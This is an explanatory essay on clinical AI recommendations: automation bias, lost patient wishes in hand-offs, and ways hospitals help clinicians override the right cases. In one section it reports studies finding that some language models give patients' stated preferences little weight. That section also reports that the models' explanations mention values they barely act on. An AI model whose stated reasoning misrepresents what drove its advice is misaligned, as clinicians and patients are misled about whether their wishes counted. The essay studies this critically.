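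### How one clinician's acceptance becomes the next one's record

Small losses add up when each clinician works from the previous one's summary. If a clinician who knows about a patient's wish has a probability *r* of including it in the summary, the chance that it is still passed on after *n* hand-offs is *r*ⁿ. When *r* is 90%, only about 66% of wishes are still passed on after four hand-offs.

The result is much better if clinicians sometimes go back to the original note or ask the patient. Let *k* be the chance that they do. The chance that the clinician after the *n*th hand-off knows the wish is then

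*P*ₙ = *k* + (1 − *k*)*rP*ₙ₋₁,

where *P*₀ is 1. If *k* is a half and *r* is still 90%, the chance is about 91% after four hand-offs and hardly falls after that, because each return to the source repairs any earlier losses. The calculation assumes that the original note is correct and that the patient hasn't changed her mind.

Hospital teams may not often go back to the patient. Choi, Osterberg and Record (2023), in *Exploring Ward Team Handoffs of Overnight Admissions*, observed five teams during 30 morning hand-offs at one teaching hospital. The teams spent less time confirming histories and examining patients at the bedside than on other work, such as reviewing data in a conference room. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the study describes how a ward can come to rely on what the night team wrote.

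Once the night physician accepts the recommendation, the next physician finds in the record a model's advice to transfer Ruth to intensive care, a colleague's agreement and an order for full treatment. The next physician could mistake these for three independent reasons, although none of them reflects Ruth's wish. The radiologists who gained nothing from AI made a similar mistake when they treated its reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. A model that uses existing orders as input could add to the problem, because its next recommendation would be based on a patient already receiving intensive care.

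The clinician who knows a patient's wish may also lack the authority to act on it. Suppose Ruth told a nurse at midnight that she never wanted to go back to intensive care. At the Shenzhen hospital with the AI-enabled ward, nurses must consult a physician before overriding the AI's treatment advice. This rule is reasonable, because a remark at midnight may not be a considered refusal and a physician can find out whether it was. But nurses need approval only to depart from the advice, so if the physician is busy and doesn't call back, the recommendation stands.

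Pharmacists have more power over drugs than nurses do over transfers. They can often hold a prescription until the physician answers a question about it, as the pharmacists who phoned prescribers about warfarin did in the Pennsylvania trial. A pharmacist can't hold a transfer to intensive care this way, because it doesn't involve a prescription. In Ruth's case, the nurse knew of a reason to stop the transfer but had to rely on the physician to stop it, and the physician was unaware of any reason to.

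### Whether a second person removes automation bias

A hospital might hope that two people would be less likely than one to accept bad advice. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested this with 144 students on a simulated flight task, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced most events that needed a response, but it missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

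Both students in each pair were responsible for watching the instruments. One pressed all the buttons, while the other also did multiplication problems to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs did not do significantly better than students working alone. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

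Two independent observers should have done far better. If each person misses 31% of events (1.85 out of 6) and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.6 out of 6). Both students were probably waiting for the aid. In another experiment in the report, students without an aid missed 0.18 of six such events, while those with one missed 2.44. People also tend to put in less effort when they share a task, which could have cancelled out the benefit of a second observer.

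Reminders to verify the aid's instructions made no difference, but explaining automation bias beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions that participants followed. Skitka (2000) later published the comparison of pairs and individuals in an aviation journal, in *Automation bias and errors*. A parallel study at NASA also found automation bias in two-person crews of real pilots, but it tested no pilots working alone, so it couldn't show whether the second pilot helped.

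Students watching gauges work in very different conditions from clinicians on a hospital ward. The experiment is most relevant to two clinicians who look at the same screen, such as a resident and a supervisor who both read the model's advice about Ruth. It is much less relevant to colleagues who know different things, because both students had the same instruments. The nurse who talked to Ruth had information that the physician and the model lacked, and that information makes such a colleague valuable even if two people are no more vigilant than one.

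### Whether models act on preferences they are given

None of the studies of hand-offs or patients' wishes described above tested a model that recommends treatment. It is still a fairly safe inference that losing a patient's wish in a hand-off also makes the model's advice worse, because software can't account for information it doesn't have. Giving the model the wish would solve the problem only if the model used it, and researchers have begun to test separately whether models use the wishes they are given.

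Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on two cases. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary-care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions. One stated no preference, and each of the other 12 added a sentence in which the patient expressed one, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The 12 preferences were opposite positions on six subjects. Each model answered each version once, for a total of 104 trials.

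The models also scored their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Every response to a stated preference acknowledged it, but the scores shifted by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, depending on the model. Basu divides this average shift by 4, the largest possible shift on the scale, to get a sensitivity index.

| Model | Score with no preference stated | Sensitivity index | Moves in the expected direction |
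|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

The paper also describes these moves as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but they are 13% to 27% on its own index. Even the higher figures may understate how responsive the models were. Claude 4.5 Sonnet started at 2, so it could move down by only one point for a patient who wanted less treatment, and its index for that patient could not exceed 0.25.

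It is also unclear how far a patient's preference should shift a model's recommendation. By the treatment-threshold formula, a preference changes the right decision only if it moves the patient's threshold past the probability of disease. A patient with chest pain who prefers natural remedies may still need the same test. Recommendations that stay the same or shift the wrong way after a patient states a clear preference are more worrying than small shifts, because the model has acknowledged the patient without taking the preference into account. But the models rated their own advice, no clinician checked whether the treatments themselves had changed, and two cases are too few to rank the models.

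Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better. Making the model list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced its sensitivity. Making it score each treatment against those values raised the share of its moves in the right direction from 50% to 62.5% in the one case tested, but that is a difference of one move out of eight and could easily be chance.

In a larger study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) examined what models do when a patient's wishes conflict with other aims. They prepared 50 cases, each with two defensible recommendations and the wishes of the patient or someone speaking for the patient. They marked whether each recommendation promotes or violates four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness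 to others). Twelve language models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

To work out priorities from choices, the method gives a recommendation +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two recommendations on a value is Δ. The method then finds the weights *w* that best fit the decision-maker's choices, using

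log-odds of choosing the first option = sum of *w* × Δ over the four values.

In Ruth's case, suppose intensive care promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, while comfort care promotes autonomy and is neutral on the rest. Δ is −2 for autonomy and +1 for beneficence. A decision-maker who gives autonomy a weight of 1 and beneficence a weight of 0.5 has log-odds of −1.5 and chooses intensive care 18% of the time. If the weight on autonomy falls to 0.2, the log-odds rise to 0.1 and the decision-maker chooses intensive care 52% of the time, despite knowing exactly what Ruth wants.

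Chandak and colleagues convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy's share was 44% for the physicians as a group, but 6% to 13% for four of the models: GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range among individual physicians. In Basu's study, GPT-5.2 also gave the most aggressive advice when the patient had stated no preference.

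The models respond to what patients want. When the researchers reversed the sentences about values in the cases, three leading models changed 23% of their decisions, compared with less than 9% when the researchers only reworded them. It is hard to say whether 23% is too low without physicians' answers to the reversed cases. The physicians' 44% isn't a correct answer either, because doctors often misjudge what patients want, and giving more weight to autonomy isn't always better. In one case, a psychiatric emergency, the choice is whether to keep a patient in hospital involuntarily, and both the physicians and the models were sharply divided.

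Both studies suggest that a model's reassuring explanation is poor evidence that it gave a patient's preference much weight. In the larger study, the models' explanations mentioned on average 86% of the values at stake on both sides, even though some models gave autonomy little weight in their choices. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of physicians supported either option, but most models nearly always gave the same answer when asked again. A patient who disagrees with one physician may find that the next takes a different view, but a hospital with a single model would apply the same priorities to every patient.

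### Labels for a model's values

The RAISE Symposium, a meeting on responsible AI in healthcare, has proposed "Values In the Model" labels, somewhat like nutrition labels on food. As Basu describes them, they would disclose a system's default values about resources and business models, such as a tendency to save an insurer money. They would also disclose its default values about the care of individual patients, including how it weighs risk, quality of life and the patient's preferences. A hospital could use the labels to compare products before buying one, and a physician could use them to see which values a model tends to favor.

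The two studies provide early versions of what such a label might contain, as well as reasons for caution. GPT-5.2's default score was 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so a single score for the whole model would be misleading. When different physicians marked the values in Chandak's cases, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The ranking of models by how closely they resembled the physicians was more stable. A label could therefore state with some confidence that a model differs a lot from a panel of physicians, but not that it ranks avoiding harm above fairness. The label would also need updating with every new version of the model.

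The law may eventually require more than a label. In the University of Minnesota's *Use of AI in Healthcare Decisions Could Violate Patient Rights*, the law professor Susan Wolf argues that healthcare providers could violate patients' rights by using AI tools that favour outcomes over patients' preferences. A hospital that had Ruth's refusal in its records would have to explain why it bought a model that couldn't process that refusal.

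A label might have warned the night physician that the model tended to recommend intensive treatment, but every patient on the ward would have had the same one. Ruth needed a more specific warning, such as a line beside the recommendation stating that the model had no information about her wishes. That would have given the physician a reason to open the admission note before accepting the transfer.

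## Which arrangements help clinicians override the right cases

Telling physicians to distrust the software can get them to reject more wrong advice, but they will probably reject more right advice too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a physician corrects 40 of these but wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 right ones. After a stern warning, the same physician corrects 60 and wrongly overrides 90. Patients are worse off, because the warning led to 20 more corrections but 45 more errors. A better arrangement would make overriding more selective, so that the physician corrects 60 errors and still wrongly overrides only 45 right recommendations.

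Measures meant to help clinicians override the right cases often fail to do so. When a citation seemed to support the advice, physicians in a study by Chanda and colleagues adopted correct advice more often but resisted wrong advice much less often.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi and colleagues first found that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. Their second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosis assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

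The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a two-part *nudge*, a change in presentation that steers people without forcing them. The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, shown to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second part was a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Three language models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. According to the trial's registry entry, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant that it was 100%.

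Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the amount by which wrong advice lowered physicians' scores in the first trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the nudge made physicians more selective. If the nudge helped only in the three cases with wrong advice, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points with wrong advice and a loss of 5 with right advice would give almost the same average. At a hospital whose software is wrong only 5% of the time, physicians would gain 0.05 × 15, or about 0.8 points, in the first scenario, but lose 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20, or about 3.8 points, in the second.

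It is also uncertain how much time physicians need to benefit from a red light, which helps only if they can stop and think about it. The plan gave both groups about 75 minutes for the six cases, so the higher scores didn't depend on a longer session. But that is more than 12 minutes for each written case, whereas the median visit in the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues lasted 11 minutes, including talking to the patient and examining them.

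The light also has to be accurate. Researchers wrote the errors into the advice, so GPT-5.1 and the other two models had a fair chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the same model may well rate it highly, and the other two may make the same error. Averaging can also hide a low rating from one model. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and two models rate a wrong recommendation at 95% while the third rates it at 60%, the average is 83% and the light is orange. Many correct recommendations will probably be orange too, because green requires full confidence from all three models.

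Even a good warning light gives mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it turns red 450 times, and 400 of those (89%) mark errors. If only 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, it turns red 114 times, and 16 of those (14%) mark errors. Physicians would soon learn that a red light is usually a false alarm, as they have with drug alerts.

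The trial can't show which part of the nudge helped, because physicians got both parts or neither. Other evidence suggests that displaying the algorithm's confidence isn't always enough. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists could see the AI's probabilities but still did worse with the AI than without it when those probabilities were uncertain.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

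Clinicians can also record their own judgement before the software shows its answer. A physician who has already written "benign cyst" can see when the software's answer differs, and has some reasoning to weigh against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about software security, notes that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance on AI.

Having physicians answer before they see the AI's output is far from complete protection against wrongly deferring to it. All the physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model's answer contradicted theirs. In the randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's output after giving their own answer scored about as well as those who saw it first.

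*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on 82 difficult endocrinology cases, using PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. Five junior specialists made their own diagnoses, then saw PULSE's and could revise. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start. The table gives the range across physicians in each group, with the paper's percentages converted into cases.

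| | Diagnosed first | Saw PULSE from the start |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis right, of 82 cases | 39–46 | 37–51 |
| Physician right, of 35 cases where PULSE was wrong | 0–3 | 3–14 |
| Physician wrong, of 47 cases where PULSE was right | 4–10 | 6–20 |

Physicians who made their own diagnosis before seeing PULSE's advice ended up agreeing with it more often than those who saw it from the start, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rejected little of its right advice, but they finished with the right diagnosis in almost none of the cases where it was wrong. Neither order clearly made physicians better at choosing which advice to override.

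This is weak evidence about the effect of the order, because the groups were small, contained different people and differed in experience. A clinician who has struggled alone with a rare disease case may simply assume that the AI's answer is correct. A randomised comparison that counted both kinds of error would be more convincing.

Whether or not this result holds, recording the first judgement also lets a hospital count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's recommendation.

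### Sending only some cases to a person

A hospital can choose which cases physicians review instead of making them better at choosing what to override. This can help because the same physician may improve on a model's uncertain answers but make its confident ones worse.

Take a physician who wrongly overrides 5% of right recommendations and corrects 40% of wrong ones. Suppose a model is confident in 700 of 1,000 cases, of which it gets 99% right, and uncertain in the other 300, of which it gets 70% right. Alone, it makes 693 + 210 = 903 good decisions. If the physician reviews everything, the total is

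903 × 0.95 + 97 × 0.40 ≈ 897,

which is slightly worse. If the physician reviews only the uncertain cases, it is

693 + 210 × 0.95 + 90 × 0.40 ≈ 929.

The gain from selective referral depends on the model being uncertain in the cases it gets wrong. A model that has no data on a patient's wishes can recommend, with complete confidence, a treatment the patient has refused. Selective referral is therefore better suited to tasks where the image contains most of the relevant information, such as the first reading of a mammogram, than to decisions about intensive care.

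*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this approach on past mammograms. Two thresholds divided the software's scores into normal, uncertain and suspicious. The software classified the first group as normal, and radiologists read the other two without being told which were which. A *safety net* warned radiologists if they judged a mammogram normal when the software was confident it was suspicious. In the simulation, the combination did better than either the radiologists or the software alone.

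### What happened to the warnings in Germany

A version of this system then went into use in Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either suspects cancer, they and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference to decide whether to recall her for more tests.

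The AI put a "normal" tag on mammograms it classified as clearly unsuspicious, but radiologists could still read every one. It also had a safety net for mammograms it classified as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these without a warning. If the radiologist found nothing, the software showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the warning. The table tracks these warnings among the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the AI.

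| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough for a warning | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had found nothing, so the warning appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Accepting warnings was often worthwhile. About 38% of the resulting recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some. Sixty-one of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so some of these women may have had treatment they didn't need.

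Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. If 2% did, radiologists missed about 23 cancers and accepted 90% of the warnings for women who had cancer. If 10% did, they missed about 116 and accepted only 64%. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for cancers that appear over the following two to three years. Until those results are available, PRAIM is good evidence that radiologists found cancers by accepting warnings, but not that they rejected the right warnings.

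More is known about the opposite kind of override, in which a radiologist was suspicious of a mammogram that the AI had tagged as normal. These overrides led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 95 recalls per cancer. Accepted warnings led to fewer than three recalls per cancer. By the treatment-threshold formula, the override recalls were worthwhile only if finding one cancer is worth at least 94 needless recalls, which some women would accept and others wouldn't.

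Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms the AI tagged as normal, which would have removed the chance to override those tags. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and cancer detection still 16.7% higher. In the study itself, radiologists did read those mammograms, for a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for mammograms the AI left unclassified and 99 for those in the safety net. The extra time therefore went to a small number of cases where there was a specific reason for it.

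Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. These figures rely heavily on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the "normal" ones but switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and recalls were more common with AI. The randomised trial MASAI, which used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram, found a similar 20% increase in cancers detected, with slightly more recalls.

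The best evidence from real patients for selective arrangements therefore comes from screening. PRAIM also tested having clinicians decide before seeing the warning, again on real patients, but it had no group that saw the warning from the start. The evidence for Qazi's nudge and Huang's two workflows comes only from written cases. The Kenyan trial tested Penda Health's coloured alerts on real patients, but the colours show how serious a problem is rather than how confident the model is.

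### Treating disagreement as a reason to look again

A PRAIM radiologist could accept a warning without deciding that the AI was right, because the mammogram then went to colleagues, who recalled about half of the women. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) defend a similar idea on philosophical grounds in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. They think a disagreement between a clinician and an AI system is often useful because it can reveal uncertainty that neither answer shows alone.

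Their example is a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. Guidelines don't settle the question.

Pozzi and colleagues reject three general rules for such cases. If physicians defer to the AI because it is accurate, the decision may leave out what they learned from the patient. If they overrule the AI whenever they disagree with it, there is little point in having it. The third rule, proposed by Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, requires a second physician's opinion whenever the first disagrees with the AI's diagnosis. Getting that opinion takes time when a clot may need prompt treatment, and the second physician may suggest a third option.

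Instead, they want the physician to ask where the disagreement comes from. The AI may have worked mainly from the scan, while Dr Parker has also seen the patient. Or she and the AI may have the same facts but weigh the risk of bleeding differently, or differ about what matters most to the patient. Depending on the answer, she might repeat a test, ask the patient or adjust the dose. She might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had first proposed.

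The main objection is that this gives a busy physician very little guidance. Pozzi and colleagues criticise official guidelines for saying that humans may overrule AI without saying when they should. But they also conclude that no standard protocol for disagreements is desirable, so the physician still has to decide when to overrule. Someone covering dozens of patients at night can't investigate every disagreement, and without a rule will probably investigate the easiest or most annoying ones. A compromise can also be worse than either answer. If the clot is harmless, even a short course of blood thinners exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding without any benefit.

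The objection is strong against using Pozzi and colleagues' approach everywhere, but weaker where disagreements are rare and important. In PRAIM, warnings appeared for fewer than 1% of women, so radiologists had time to look again. A hospital that shows thousands of drug alerts a day would have to remove most of them before using the approach. The three sources of disagreement would also make a usable short checklist, though Pozzi and colleagues don't propose one.

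An approach that starts from disagreement misses cases where the physician and the software agree but are both wrong. The night physician agreed with the recommendation to send Ruth to intensive care, so nothing prompted a review of the decision. Pozzi and colleagues warn that agreement can give false reassurance.

### Requiring a reason

Their warning also applies to software that requires a reason for an override. Having to give a reason makes the physician pause and leaves a record that a pharmacist or the next physician can check. In principle, a physician who can't think of a good reason will reconsider, and one who knows the patient tolerated the drug last year will type that and carry on.

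A physician in a hurry can choose the first reason on the list, and a stock answer such as "will monitor" proves little. No trial seems to have compared overrides with and without a required reason, so it is unknown whether requiring one makes physicians more selective. The closest evidence comes from the Pennsylvania trial of a nearly hard stop, in which the extra effort of getting past the alert also kept some patients from drugs they needed.

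Asking physicians for a reason only when they disagree with the algorithm makes agreeing easier. Pozzi and colleagues object to this because nobody knows in advance whether the physician or the algorithm is right. A hospital could reduce the imbalance by also asking for a reason in a random sample of acceptances. This would take some time, but it would show how many physicians can explain the advice they followed.

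### Counting overrides without setting a quota

A hospital can find patterns in its records that no individual physician can see, such as one ward rejecting nearly every sepsis alert. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) used system data from every consultation at Penda Health's clinics between February and October 2024 to measure how clinicians took up its AI advice. They also interviewed 42 staff members, mostly clinical officers and managers. Interviews can help explain why someone ignored the advice, which a log can't show.

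Logged agreement is also easy to misread, because a physician may have reached the same conclusion without the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion from the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI's wrong suggestion was hidden, physicians still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). Many of the matching errors would therefore have happened anyway, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. A hospital can get a similar baseline by running the software for some clinicians without showing them its suggestions, as Penda did.

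Setting targets for how often physicians accept or override advice is riskier than counting how often they do. A high acceptance target, like the Saudi one for antibiotic advice, can force physicians to follow wrong advice. A hospital worried about automation bias might instead want proof that its physicians override, and expect them to reject 10% of recommendations. If the model is right 98% of the time, physicians who meet that target will be rejecting correct advice in at least 8 of every 10 overrides.

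Clinicians can also meet a target without changing the patient's care. Penda's model receives only what the clinician writes, so a clinician under pressure to clear red alerts could reword the record and leave the prescription as it was. There is no evidence that this happened at Penda, but it becomes more tempting once pay or promotion depends on meeting the target.

A hospital needs to know how many wrong recommendations its physicians correct and how many right ones they override. It can estimate both by reviewing samples of overrides and acceptances. Suppose physicians override 500 of 10,000 recommendations. Reviewers check 100 of the overrides and find 60 appropriate, which suggests that about 300 overrides corrected an error and 200 rejected a correct recommendation. They also check 100 of the 9,500 acceptances and find one error, which suggests that physicians accepted about 95 wrong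 recommendations. Physicians would then be correcting roughly three-quarters of the model's errors.

That estimate is much less certain than it looks. One error in a sample of 100 is consistent with a total of about 2 to 500 accepted errors, so physicians might be correcting anywhere from just over a third to nearly all of the model's mistakes. To narrow that range, the hospital would have to check many more of the recommendations that everyone agreed with, which most audits examine least. Reviewing more overrides would hardly help.
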